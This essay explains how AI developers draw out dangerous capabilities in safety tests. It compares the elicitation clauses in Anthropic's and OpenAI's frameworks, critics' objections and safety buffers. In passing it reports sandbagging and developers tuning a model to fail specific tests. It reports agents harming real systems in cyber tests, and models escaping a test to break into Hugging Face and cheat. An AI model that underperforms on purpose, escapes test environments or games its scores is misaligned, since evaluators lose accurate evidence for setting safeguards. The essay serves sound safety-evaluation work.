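# How AI developers justify the effort they spend drawing out dangerous capabilities in safety tests, and what outside critics say

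## Why safety tests push a model harder than ordinary use does

Elicitation is the work of getting a trained AI model to show the most it can do. Companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude) do this before a release, when they check whether a new model could help somebody make a biological weapon, break into computer networks or automate AI research. A model that can't do such a task under casual questioning may succeed with clearer instructions, software tools and a few more tries. The developer therefore has to decide how much effort to put into elicitation, which matters because it uses the test results to help decide how much protection to put around the model.

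Dangerous-capability tests range from cheap to very expensive. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the large developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes a cheap test in which testers give the new model standard question sets and compare its scores with those of an older model the developer already considers safe. A narrower test checks for a single skill that experts consider the bottleneck in some attack, such as a laboratory technique that a novice would lack. In the expensive tests, participants carry out a long series of the attack's steps using harmless substitutes, some with the model's help and some without, and the testers compare how far each group gets.

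Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have each published a frontier safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. These frameworks center on capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous capability at which the company commits to stronger safeguards. One common threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The safeguards may include blocking harmful requests and tightening security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone with a copy of them can run the model.

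Developers sometimes apply stronger safeguards before they have proof that a model has crossed a capability threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a set of stronger safeguards called ASL-3 without having determined that the model needed them. The model had done clearly better than its predecessor on key tests, and the company could not rule out the need. In 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same chemical and biological protections as Claude Opus 5, "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities". CB-1 is one of the company's levels for such weapons. A developer that wants to release a model with lighter protection needs a rule-out evaluation, in which it takes the model's failure on a test as evidence that the model is below the capability threshold.

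### What testers do to raise the score

Suppose a developer tests a new model on twenty practice networks, each with a planted security flaw and a hidden file. Each network is a separate task, which the model solves by getting the file. Experts have told the developer that a model able to solve ten of the tasks would be of real use to a criminal gang, so the developer sets its alarm level at ten.

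A tester begins by pasting the task descriptions into the chat product that customers will use. The model solves two tasks and refuses eight. Refusals don't show whether the model could do the tasks, so the tester switches to a helpful-only model, a version without the training to refuse harmful requests, which solves four. Given a command line to run programs and read their output, it solves six. With a better prompt that tells it to plan first and check its work before answering, it solves seven. The tester then builds a scaffold, software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated steps so it can work as an agent, and it solves nine. When the tester allows five attempts at each task and counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds (written as pass@5), the total rises to twelve. Finally, the developer fine-tunes the model by training it a little further on worked examples of similar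 break-ins, and it solves fourteen.

Nobody changed the model's weights as its score rose from four to twelve. If the developer had stopped at seven, this would have been under-elicitation, which means testing with so little elicitation that the model scores below what it could do. The elicitation gap, the difference between the measured score and the score that more elicitation would reach, would have been seven tasks, or more if a more skilled tester could have got past fourteen. Seven is also below the alarm level, so the developer would have released the model with the lighter safeguards.

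Whether it is fair to give a model five attempts depends on the kind of attack. A hacker knows at once when he has the file he wants and can keep trying until he gets it, but someone with five laboratory protocols may not know which of them works.

Real gaps can be larger than the one in the invented example. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a type of memory fault, in a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. After a project named Naptime gave the same model a new scaffold, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them over several attempts.

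The choice of scaffold can still matter for models newer and stronger than GPT-4 Turbo. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold, then tested five recent models with three scaffolds on general-assistant tasks such as browsing the web and reading files. The prediction failed. On the harder tasks, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 varied by 28 percentage points depending on the scaffold, more than that of the smaller Claude models, while the accuracy of GPT-5.5 varied by only 6. The 28-point figure needs some care because it excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and falls to 14 if those runs count as wrong answers. The baseline scaffold also used a different web tool from the other two. But even a 14-point difference could move a model past an alarm level.

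Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed techniques that improve a model's capabilities after its main training run. For each technique, they estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. Most matched more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase, even though fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The multiples are rough because they compare results across different benchmarks. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes elicitation as part science and part craft, with methods that transfer poorly between models and tasks.

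### What a failed attempt shows

If the invented model gets the file out of network number six, it can break into that network, and later failures don't change that. If it doesn't get the file, the tester has learned only that this version of the model did not succeed with this prompt, these tools and this many tries. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a success sets a lower bound on what a model can do, but a failure sets no upper bound, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have found the best way to elicit the capability.

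METR, a research non-profit that tests frontier models, acknowledged in its March 2024 elicitation guidelines that if another team tried a hundred strategies, one of them might produce a large gain within a week. It therefore asks testers to declare only that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. Scores can also understate a model's capability if the model holds back during the test (sandbagging). *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues formally that behaviour alone gives no upper bound on capability unless the model cooperates.

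A model can also fail through bad luck. If it succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. Suppose the invented model has a 5% chance of getting through one especially hard network. The chance that it fails twenty times in a row is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so twenty straight failures would not be unusual. It takes 59 straight failures to bring that probability below 5%, or 299 if the model's success rate is 1%. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, treats negative findings as a statistical test of whether the true success rate lies below some safety threshold. The paper applies this approach to published evaluations and concludes that several widely cited negative findings rest on too little data for the policy claims attached to them.

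However, running more trials only makes it less likely that a model's failures were due to bad luck. If a model fails 59 times with a faulty scaffold, that is good evidence of how it performs with that scaffold, but it doesn't show what the model would do with a working one.

A rule-out evaluation can still be useful, and Barnett and Thiergart, who are otherwise highly critical of such evaluations, say where it could work. For misuse by people, the tester only needs to do better than the attackers would, not reach the model's absolute limit. Testers may have a helpful-only model, permission to fine-tune and colleagues who trained the model. If they cannot get ten of the twenty files with all that, an amateur with a chat subscription probably cannot either. Concluding from a failed attempt that attackers would fail too is less safe when the attacker is a state with money and specialists, or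 when somebody steals the weights and can then do most of what the tester could. The conclusion also does not cover a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human had managed to bring out.

### Reasons for going beyond expected use

Customers in the example get two files out of twenty. Why should the developer care about the fourteen?

METR gives three reasons. The first is that somebody may modify the model. A thief could fine-tune stolen weights, as could an employee with access, or anyone if the developer publishes the weights. The second applies even if the weights are perfectly secure. Users of a widely released model will try a great many approaches, and it is hard to set an upper limit on what clever prompting and tooling might achieve. The third concerns trust between the developer and outside evaluators. A developer could tune its model to fail the particular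 tasks in a test while keeping most of the underlying skill. In the example, a little training could make the model fail whenever it meets a planted flaw and a hidden file. Testers are more likely to notice this if they actively work to raise the score than if they simply ask the model to do the tasks and record a low score.

Another reason to push harder in tests is that, according to the Frontier Model Forum, elicitation techniques outside the company keep improving, often quickly after a release. A capability nobody could draw out at launch may therefore be within reach some months later. The Forum suggests that developers leave room for this, for example with a safety buffer, or treat a test result as valid for a limited period.

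These reasons justify different amounts of work. The risk of theft is a reason to fine-tune the model on break-ins, but a weak one if the weights are secure and customers cannot fine-tune the model. The large number of users is a reason to use better prompts, scaffolds and repeated attempts, however good the security is. The Forum says testers should match what the relevant adversaries would realistically achieve, given their resources and alternatives. That standard is sensible, but testers still have to decide which adversaries are relevant and what they would realistically achieve.

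### What the extra effort costs

Good elicitation takes skilled people away from other work. According to Starace, an independent researcher, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its study of how long a task AI agents can complete, and used lighter elicitation for the rest. Computing costs also rise, since five attempts at each task cost roughly five times as much as one. In a study of the elicitation gap, Starace switched off the models' extended reasoning because pilot runs showed its cost growing unpredictably, so that study's elicitation was incomplete too. Better test procedures can save some of this expense. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi describe a test that stops as soon as the evidence is sufficient and needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

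Testing also takes time. The Frontier Model Forum says testers can finish automated comparisons within days, while bottleneck tests take from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first findings look worrying. Full simulations of an attack require so many resources that the Forum doubts developers can run one for every model.

Realistic tests can also cause harm. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber evaluation in which the institute gave agents internet access because an attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents took action against real people and systems. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests while it tightened its controls.

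A tester who pushes hard may overestimate the model. METR warns of models that have memorised a task's solution from their training data, and of scoring bugs that credit a wrong answer. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a cybersecurity test, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and obtained information that helped them cheat. Their scores would have been worthless as a measure of how well they could do the intended tasks, and the break-in was better evidence of their abilities. Human trials have a similar bias, since the organisers supply a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, which a real attacker would have to find.

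If testers overestimate a model's dangerous capabilities, the developer pays for safeguards it did not need, and security researchers with legitimate requests get refused. Still, METR worries more about developers explaining away inconvenient successes. It would let testers alter and re-run a task after a suspicious success only if there is a clear bug or a new human trial shows that the task has become easier. This strictness seems right, because underestimating a dangerous model could leave it with light safeguards.

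### Three complaints from outside

Critics' bluntest complaint is that developers try too little, leaving out techniques an attacker would use or applying them half-heartedly, and so find only part of what a model can do. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that current evaluations either failed to draw out models' full capabilities or missed important threats altogether.

Critics also object that the tests are too short. A tester may have only a week or two with a model that the public will then work with for months, so even a willing tester can't try a scaffold that takes three weeks to build.

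The complaint about definitions is the hardest for a developer to answer with more work, because it concerns what the developer promised. Phrases such as "best techniques", "realistic attackers" and "significant effort" do not specify how much effort is required. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates one framework fairly well for tying elicitation to the resources of likely attackers, but faults it for not specifying those resources or the amount of compute used for fine-tuning. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) likewise asks testers to specify whom their tests are meant to represent. With wording this loose, one developer could stop at seven files and another at fourteen, and both could claim to have matched a realistic attacker. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, makes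 the same objection to published results, arguing that a claim about what a model can do is only a claim about one test configuration if the elicitation behind it is not described.

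## How much effort the developers promise

An outsider judging whether a company tried hard enough has to start with what the company said it would do. The four points that matter are whose effort the test must match, what resources the testers get, which techniques they must use, and when they may stop.

Anthropic has published every version of its framework since 2023. It first expressed the effort it promised as a percentage, then compared its testers with attackers, and now promises "significant effort". OpenAI also compares its testers with attackers, but specifies more precisely what the testers should do.

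### One percent of the training cost

The first version of Anthropic's frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), required the stronger ASL-3 safeguards for any model that could substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. This applied whether the model met either condition immediately or only after further work costing "less than 1% of the total training cost". That work could include fine-tuning, scaffolds, tools and better prompts, using the best techniques the company knew of at the time.

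In the 2023 text, the 1% was part of the definition of a dangerous model. It set how much later improvement Anthropic would count against the original model. A model that became dangerous only after work that took 2% fell outside the definition, however hard anyone tested it. Testers did not have to use the full 1% themselves, but they had to find out what somebody else could do with it. In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic later summarized the old rule as "using 1% of compute for elicitation", which treats the figure as a budget for testers.

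Anthropic thought fine-tuning could almost certainly remove a model's safety training for less than 1% of the cost of training the model. It therefore gave a model no credit for refusing to help with a weapon.

A separate clause required Anthropic's testers to use "close to our best capabilities elicitation techniques". Anthropic conceded that nobody could yet put a true upper bound on what a generative model can do, but it wanted to avoid underestimating what a thief might get a stolen model to do. The clause held the testers to the standard of the company's own engineers, which is demanding because those engineers' job is to make the model perform well. An employee could check compliance by asking whether the product teams used any technique that the safety testers had left out, but outsiders could not, because they don't know what the company's best techniques are.

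Anthropic also wrote down what it would do if it found that its testers had failed to draw out the full abilities of a model already on sale, and that the model could in fact pass the tests for dangerous capabilities. It would stop supplying the model to new customers and look for serious risks among existing customers.

### Matching the attackers

Anthropic dropped the 1% figure in version 2.0, from October 2024. According to the changelog, testers now had to "match expected efforts of potential adversaries". The company explained that "specific methodologies may become outdated when new research developments are introduced". The changelog lists no change to the elicitation rules in the next two updates, so version 2.2, from May 2025, shows what replaced the figure.

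In that version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promises to show that researchers with "enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers" cannot get sufficiently useful results from the model. The word "extrapolate" means that testers may do part of what an attacker could do and estimate the rest, for instance by judging from two weeks of work what a criminal group would manage in six months. Anthropic did not explain how to make such an estimate.

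It was more definite about techniques. Testers had to assume that attackers might jailbreak the model (get round its refusals with crafted prompts) or steal its weights, so they had to test versions without the safety training. They would also consider what an attacker could gain from "scaffolding, finetuning, and expert prompting". At minimum, they would fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less. Anyone with the test records could check whether all three were done, but these are the easy steps, and the minimum does not include repeated attempts or fine-tuning on examples of the dangerous task itself.

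Anthropic did not define "realistic attackers" either, but other parts of the same document offer clues. The lower weapons threshold concerns people with something like an undergraduate science degree, and the higher one concerns moderately resourced state programs with expert teams. The section on guarding the model's weights lists the attackers Anthropic had in mind: hacktivists, criminal hackers, terrorist organizations, corporate spies and its own employees. It excludes states that target the company specifically and about ten private groups with state-level resources. Anthropic could have used a similar list for elicitation, since whoever steals a model will presumably try to get the most out of it.

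Version 2.2 also included a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Attackers are the wrong comparison for that threshold, because the people most likely to use a model that way are Anthropic's own staff, who can use every technique the company has. The old standard of "close to our best" fits that case better than its replacement.

Anthropic began with a check that took little effort, and gave a model a full assessment only if it was notably more capable than the last model to have had one. That meant a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute, adjusted to count better training methods as extra compute) or six months' worth of new elicitation methods. The company aimed to finish the assessment within about a month. If it could not show that the model was far enough below a threshold, it would treat the model as having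 crossed that threshold.

That last rule gave the company a reason to test properly, because insufficient evidence was supposed to lead to stronger safeguards. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided whether the evidence was insufficient, so the rule worked only if they were willing to say so.

Between 2023 and 2025, Anthropic also dropped a measure of effort for tests of whether outsiders could break through a product's safeguards. It had originally expected world-class experts to spend at least "many dozens of hours" on each topic. In a footnote to version 2.2, it declined to specify the number of hours, the level of access or the pass mark, arguing that a sensible pass mark depends on other things, such as how quickly the company can spot and fix a jailbreak. These tests concern the finished product rather than the model's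 raw capability.

### "Significant effort"

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. In version 3.4, which took effect that July, it promises to "put significant effort into investigating" the case for risk and into sharing what it finds. It gives capability evaluations as an example of how it might investigate. The policy no longer includes the comparison with attackers, the minimum techniques or the target of about a month. The word "elicitation" appears only in the changelog.

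Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the overall risk of its models. The report must include the capability evaluations and their results, and discuss whether the company believes it has crossed any of the thresholds. Readers can examine what was reported afterward, but the reporting requirement doesn't specify beforehand how much work testers should do. Anthropic addresses any further requirements of laws such as California's SB 53 in separate compliance documents.

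Anthropic attributes the looser wording to the speed of AI development, and writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It admits that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's. Anthropic rewrote the policy mainly because of competition. It argues that if one careful company pauses while its rivals carry on, the least careful companies will set the pace. This argument may justify making costly safeguards depend on what competitors do, but it is a weaker reason for relaxing the rules on testing, because a company can find out what its model can do without pausing for long.

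A better defence is that elicitation matters less for some thresholds than it used to. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote on its policy updates page that it was getting harder to rule out that its models could automate an entry-level researcher's work, and that ruling this out took more subjective judgement than it would like. A model crosses the new, higher threshold for automated research if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. Testers can't settle either question by getting a model to score a few points higher on a set of tasks.

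The defence doesn't work for weapons, where testers can still learn a great deal by trying. In version 3.4, Anthropic asks whether a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists in the world who know how to develop a novel weapon. A footnote describes such a team as having millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top programs. The February edition, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), had mentioned only "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". So Anthropic made its description of the attacker more exact during 2026, just after it had stopped describing the tester's work. It never requires testers to work with the budget or staff that it attributes to the attacker.

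### OpenAI's version

In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI aims to measure the full capability that "the adversary contemplated by our threat model" could extract. This adversary depends on the threshold. For biological and chemical weapons, the High threshold concerns novices with a basic technical background, and the Critical threshold includes experts trying to develop something new. OpenAI wants its tests to approximate "the high end of expected elicitation" by such people, so matching the typical attacker would not be enough.

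Some of its instructions are easy to check. Testers must use the most capable system settings and a version of the model that rarely refuses the test questions for safety reasons. A reviewer could look up the settings and count the refusals.

They must also use "the best presently-available scaffolds", which is harder to verify. OpenAI does not specify whether this includes scaffolds that only its own engineers have. Starace found that the choice of scaffold can matter a great deal, yet a company could claim to have complied whether it picked the best of two scaffolds or the best of thirty.

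OpenAI's rules on fine-tuning are less strict than Anthropic's were in 2025. OpenAI adapts its testing to the access it expects attackers to have, and gives the example of fine-tuning a model whose weights it plans to release. Anthropic's testers had to assume that somebody might steal the weights. For a closed model, OpenAI's wording allows testers to leave out fine-tuning on dangerous tasks if the company is confident in its security. If OpenAI later lets customers fine-tune the model or releases its weights, and its earlier report no longer reasonably applies, the framework applies again to the new release.

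OpenAI divides its tests into automated "scalable evaluations" and "deep dives", which can include laboratory studies and work by outside experts. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the automated tests as cheap and the deep dives as rigorous but less frequent. If a model stays below preset scores on the automated tests, the Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, may conclude that the model has not crossed a threshold and recommend no further action. The group can also ask for a deep dive. OpenAI says it relies on automated tests because it now releases models more often and needs methods that can keep up.

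This makes elicitation especially important on the cheap tests. If testers use a poor scaffold there, the model may score too low to prompt the expensive test that would have corrected the mistake. OpenAI acknowledges that any single round of elicitation gives "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", and promises to take this into account, but it doesn't say how much the advisory group should adjust a score.

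OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* connects the decision to the company's finding that a new model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The rewrite also follows the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company paused some training for two weeks and kept several research projects on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company had run additional evaluations and now believed Astra met the threshold. The company made that judgement under the Preparedness Framework and linked to its announcement of the 2025 version.

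The table sets the clauses side by side.

| | Anthropic, 2023 (version 1.0) | Anthropic, 2025 (version 2.2) | Anthropic, July 2026 (version 3.4) | OpenAI, April 2025 (version 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Whose effort must the test match?** | The company's own: "close to our best" techniques | "realistic attackers" | Not specified | "the adversary contemplated by our threat model" |
| **With what resources?** | Not specified for testers; the danger level covers later work costing "less than 1%" of training | "enough resources to extrapolate" to those attackers | "significant effort" | Enough to approximate "the high end of expected elicitation" |
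| **By which techniques?** | The best known, including fine-tuning, scaffolds, tools and prompts | At minimum "basic finetuning"; also consider scaffolds, further fine-tuning and expert prompts | Capability evaluations, as an example | Top settings, almost no refusals, "best presently-available scaffolds"; fine-tuning if attackers will have the weights |
| **When may testers stop?** | After an easy test, if it shows no warning signs | When the company has shown the model is far enough below the threshold, ideally within about a month | Not specified | When automated tests stay below preset scores and the advisory group is satisfied |

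None of the four versions gives the testers a number of attempts, a number of working hours or a sum to spend on elicitation.

### The complaint that nobody can check the wording

SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates AI companies on their risk management, objected to Anthropic's 2024 rewrite of its policy soon after it appeared. It argued that the company had replaced precise definitions with descriptions of what it hoped to achieve, so outsiders had to trust Anthropic to handle matters well where they could once verify its commitments. SaferAI also worried that a company under competitive pressure could loosen its standards as its models improved. It had expected the policy to become more specific as the company gained experience.

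Its example was the old threshold for a model that could copy itself and survive on its own. Anthropic had defined that threshold as success on half of a set of tasks, but the new version replaced it with the ability to automate a junior researcher's job or dramatically speed up AI progress. The same complaint applies to elicitation, where Anthropic replaced a percentage with the "expected efforts" of people it did not name.

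Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, was less critical of the rewrite. He accepted that a company can't easily work out in advance exactly which safeguards it will need, and he welcomed the sentence about minimum fine-tuning as the kind of detail he wanted. But he objected that loose wording leaves more to the judgment of whoever interprets it, which at Anthropic meant mainly the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. He did not think the policy would pass the "LeCun test", named after the AI scientist Yann LeCun, who doubts that AI poses a catastrophic danger. A policy passes if it would still keep a company safe when applied by someone with LeCun's views. The phrase "realistic attackers" probably fails, since a sceptic could sincerely believe that such attackers are few and incompetent.

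People who want Anthropic's policy to work can still reasonably disagree about what its wording promises. After Anthropic rewrote it, an employee who had helped with the rewrite maintained that the company had promised a full assessment at least every six months. Critics pointed out that the full assessment depends on a preliminary check, which Anthropic had promised to do only "routinely".

The best evidence for the critics comes from Anthropic. In October 2024 the company reviewed its first year under the policy and listed its shortfalls. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, replaced the sample tasks for autonomy without formally changing the policy, and in one field had not designed its tests around the safety buffer it had promised. Some evaluations had also lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers or asking the model to reason step by step.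 Anthropic considered the risk minimal, and it deserves credit for publishing the list. But staff could identify most of these shortfalls only because the old policy had specified a deadline, a set of tasks and a numerical buffer. Even the phrase "close to our best" was firm enough to show that leaving out step-by-step reasoning was a lapse. A reviewer in 2026 would probably struggle to show that an effort had not been "significant".

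### The case for leaving methods open

Anthropic's argument that methods go out of date is a good one, and its own experience supports it. Its first policy tried to ensure good tests by requiring evaluations every three months. The company says this made teams put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and better methods. The round that finished three days late was delayed because the teams were improving their elicitation. The company then extended the interval to six months.

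Wording can also look more precise than it is. SaferAI's example, success on half of a set of tasks, depended on which tasks were in the set. Anthropic had called the tasks placeholders and then changed them, and readers argued at length about whether this broke the policy. One critic accused the company of misdescribing its own threshold but later withdrew the accusation. Another reader, replying to SaferAI, agreed that the new policy was vaguer but said the old one had never been as exact as SaferAI suggested.

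Some commentators went further and preferred goals to fixed methods, though they were discussing how to keep model weights safe, not how to elicit capabilities. One first called Anthropic's new security rules far too vague but later came to accept them. This commentator reasoned that nobody yet knew which protections would matter most, so a company that committed to a particular list might waste money on the wrong ones. The commentator concluded that it was better to commit to a goal, although a strong version of such a commitment would need outside auditors. Another pointed out that the new rules were more specific than the old ones where it was most useful, because they named the attackers the company had to keep out.

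The argument applies only partly to elicitation. A goal such as "keep out criminal hackers" works because people can recognise failure when the criminals get in. The corresponding goal for elicitation would be "find everything a criminal hacker could get the model to do". Testers who fall short of that goal see only a low score, which they would also see if the model were incapable. Outsiders therefore have more need to know how hard the testers tried when the goal is elicitation.

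The argument doesn't rule out numbers either. A minimum can go out of date without doing much harm, as long as the company also promises to do more than the minimum. If basic fine-tuning becomes pointless in two years, testers will have wasted a little time on it. Anthropic was willing to put a figure on effort for security, since in version 2.2 it expected that good security would take roughly 5 to 10% of its employees. It also set a goal that people can check in the 2026 policy, where it plans to make its own staff better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programs (which pay outsiders for finding them) put together. That goal doesn't prescribe a method, and it won't go out of date as long as people take part in the programs. A company could judge its elicitation in a similar way, by whether outsiders ever draw out capabilities that its testers missed.

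### One model under each rule

The invented model from the previous section shows the practical effect of the wording. It solved seven of its twenty practice networks with a good prompt, nine with a scaffold, twelve with repeated attempts and fourteen after fine-tuning. The alarm level was ten. In this example, training the model cost $200 million and the fine-tuning cost $100,000.

The 2023 rule sets the limit at 1% of the training cost, which here is $2 million. The fine-tuning cost only 0.05%, so all fourteen networks count and the model is over the alarm level. The rule doesn't require anyone to decide who the attackers are. A tester who had stopped at seven would also have fallen short of the "close to our best" clause, since the company clearly had better techniques.

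The figure is less helpful in other cases. If cheaper training methods cut the cost of an equally capable model to $20 million, the limit falls to $200,000, even though attackers have as much money as before. If the next model costs $2 billion, the limit rises to $20 million, which is more than most criminal gangs could spend. A state that stole the weights might be willing to spend 3%, and the rule would not cover what it achieved.

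Anthropic did not specify whether the 1% included engineers' salaries, failed experiments or the cost of running the model many times, so people could dispute what counted. A company could also spend the whole $2 million on a poor set of training examples and learn very little. The survey by Davidson and colleagues suggests that a capable tester could do a lot within the limit, but the limit did not guarantee that the tester would be capable.

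Under the standard "expected efforts of potential adversaries", the test result depends on which adversary the company picks. An amateur with a chat subscription might get the model to break into seven networks. Criminals who build their own scaffold and keep trying would get it into twelve, and thieves with the weights could get it into fourteen. All three are potential adversaries, but only the amateur's result is below the alarm level. The company would also have to estimate how much time and money each kind of adversary has, and how many of each there are.

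Version 2.2 makes choosing the amateur hard to defend, because testers had to assume that theft was possible. But its minimum techniques don't settle how much effort testers must make. Testers could do the basic fine-tuning, build a good scaffold, give the model one attempt per network and stop at nine, one network short of the alarm, while meeting every listed requirement. A fair reading of the minimum would include repeated attempts, but a company in a hurry could leave them out without contradicting the text.

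OpenAI's testers would reach nine with the best settings and scaffold. Testing at "the high end of expected elicitation" should include repeated attempts, which would take them to twelve, but they could skip the specialised fine-tuning if the weights were staying on the company's servers. Most people would say the tester who stopped at seven, after switching to a version without refusals, supplying a command line and rewriting the prompt, had made a "significant effort".

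So the critics are right that the newer wording would allow lighter safeguards for this model, and Anthropic is right that 1% of the training cost was a poor measure of what attackers can do. That figure changed with the price of training, but a company could base it on the attacker instead. Before each round of tests, it could write down the budget, number of weeks and number of attempts it expects an attacker to have, then revise them for the next round. Anthropic has already described the attacker it has in mind for novel weapons, in the footnote about millions of dollars and recent PhDs.

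## Allowances for gains that arrive after the test

A developer whose tests exactly match what today's attackers can do may still fall behind them after the release. Somebody may publish a better scaffold, or the price of running the model may drop until a criminal gang can afford ten times as many attempts.

Developers can allow for later gains in three ways, all of which Anthropic has tried. They can build in a safety buffer by setting the warning level well below the level they think dangerous. They can forecast how much the model will improve before the next test and ask whether that would take it over the threshold. Or they can stop trying to show that the model is below the threshold and apply the stronger safeguards anyway.

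The developer in the invented example had no buffer, because it set its alarm at ten networks, the level that experts thought dangerous. If it had set the alarm at six, even the tester who stopped at seven would have triggered it.

### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set a numerical buffer in effective compute, which is roughly the compute a model would have needed without better training methods. If a company trains its next model with three times as much compute and methods that are three times as efficient, the new model has nine times the effective compute of the old one. A company can count the chips it uses, but it has to infer the efficiency gain from the model's performance, such as how well it predicts a set of test texts.

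Anthropic aimed for its tests to trigger a warning when a model had one sixth of the effective compute of a dangerous model, and promised to repeat them after every fourfold increase. A model just under that threshold would pass and continue training. By the next test, it would have almost four times as much effective compute, or nearly two thirds of the dangerous level, and a further gain of 1.5 times would make it dangerous. In general, a buffer of b and a testing interval of r leave a margin of b/r for everything else that might go wrong, which here is 6/4 = 1.5.

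That is the worst case. If Anthropic tested a model just under the trip point and released it without further training, the full factor of six would remain. Anthropic also promised to test every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools, so it would test a slowly growing model again before the model quadrupled.

The 1% rule already built some later improvement into the definition of T, so the remaining factor had to cover techniques the company did not yet know and anything its testers had missed. Anthropic presented the buffer mainly as a way to avoid overshooting a threshold during training. It added that higher safety levels might need a larger buffer because of how fast elicitation techniques develop.

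Setting a test to trip at one sixth of T is difficult because nobody has a model at T to compare with. Davidson and colleagues note that Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and the test tripped if the model passed at least half the tasks. Linking those thresholds to a factor of six required an estimate of how much more compute would turn a model that succeeds one time in ten into a dangerous one. If the test actually tripped at a quarter of T, a model could almost reach T before the next test, and the buffer would leave no room for better scaffolds.

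When a model triggered the test, Anthropic would pause training unless the stronger security measures were ready. It could then investigate and conclude that the test had been too cautious, with a buffer larger than sixfold. In that case it would write new tests and publish the change before continuing training. This is reasonable if the test was too cautious, but checking the size of the buffer takes the same uncertain judgment as setting it.

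The buffer also shaped Anthropic's plan for a model already on sale that turned out to be more capable than the tests had shown. If Anthropic found a safety emergency among existing customers, it would add the minimum safeguards needed to keep serving them, then conduct a detailed post-mortem and change its policy. It expected to rarely have to withdraw a model, because a model could pass the alarm level and still be some way below the dangerous one.

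This plan suits a model that runs on the company's own servers. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a developer may need a smaller buffer if it monitors how customers use the model and can cut off risky uses. But if someone stole a copy of the weights, Anthropic could not monitor or cut off their use, and the thief could keep improving the model for years.

### How much models have gained after training

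Judging whether a factor of 1.5 or six is enough requires measuring later gains in the same unit. Davidson and colleagues did this in their 2023 survey with what they call the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute C uses a technique to reach a score that would otherwise have required compute C′, the gain from that technique is C′/C.

One example concerns a verifier, a second model that picks the best of many proposed answers to a maths problem. Researchers had trained earlier verifiers on whether the final answer was right. Training a verifier on each step of the reasoning raised the score by about 8 percentage points. In the same study, a model with roughly 200 times the training compute scored 20 points higher. If the score rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, an 8-point gain is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

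The table gives some of their other estimates. These are historical figures, from models that are several generations old.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model to use a web browser | More than 13 on a question-answering test | About 0.01% |
| Asking the model to think step by step | More than 9 on many tests | None |
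| Generating 100 answers and letting a verifier choose | More than 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% |
| Training the verifier on each reasoning step | About 8 on a maths test | About 0.001% |
| Better selection among thousands of candidate programs | About 6 on a coding test | About 0.45% |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned science texts | About 5 on science tests, more than 67 on maths tests | About 10% |

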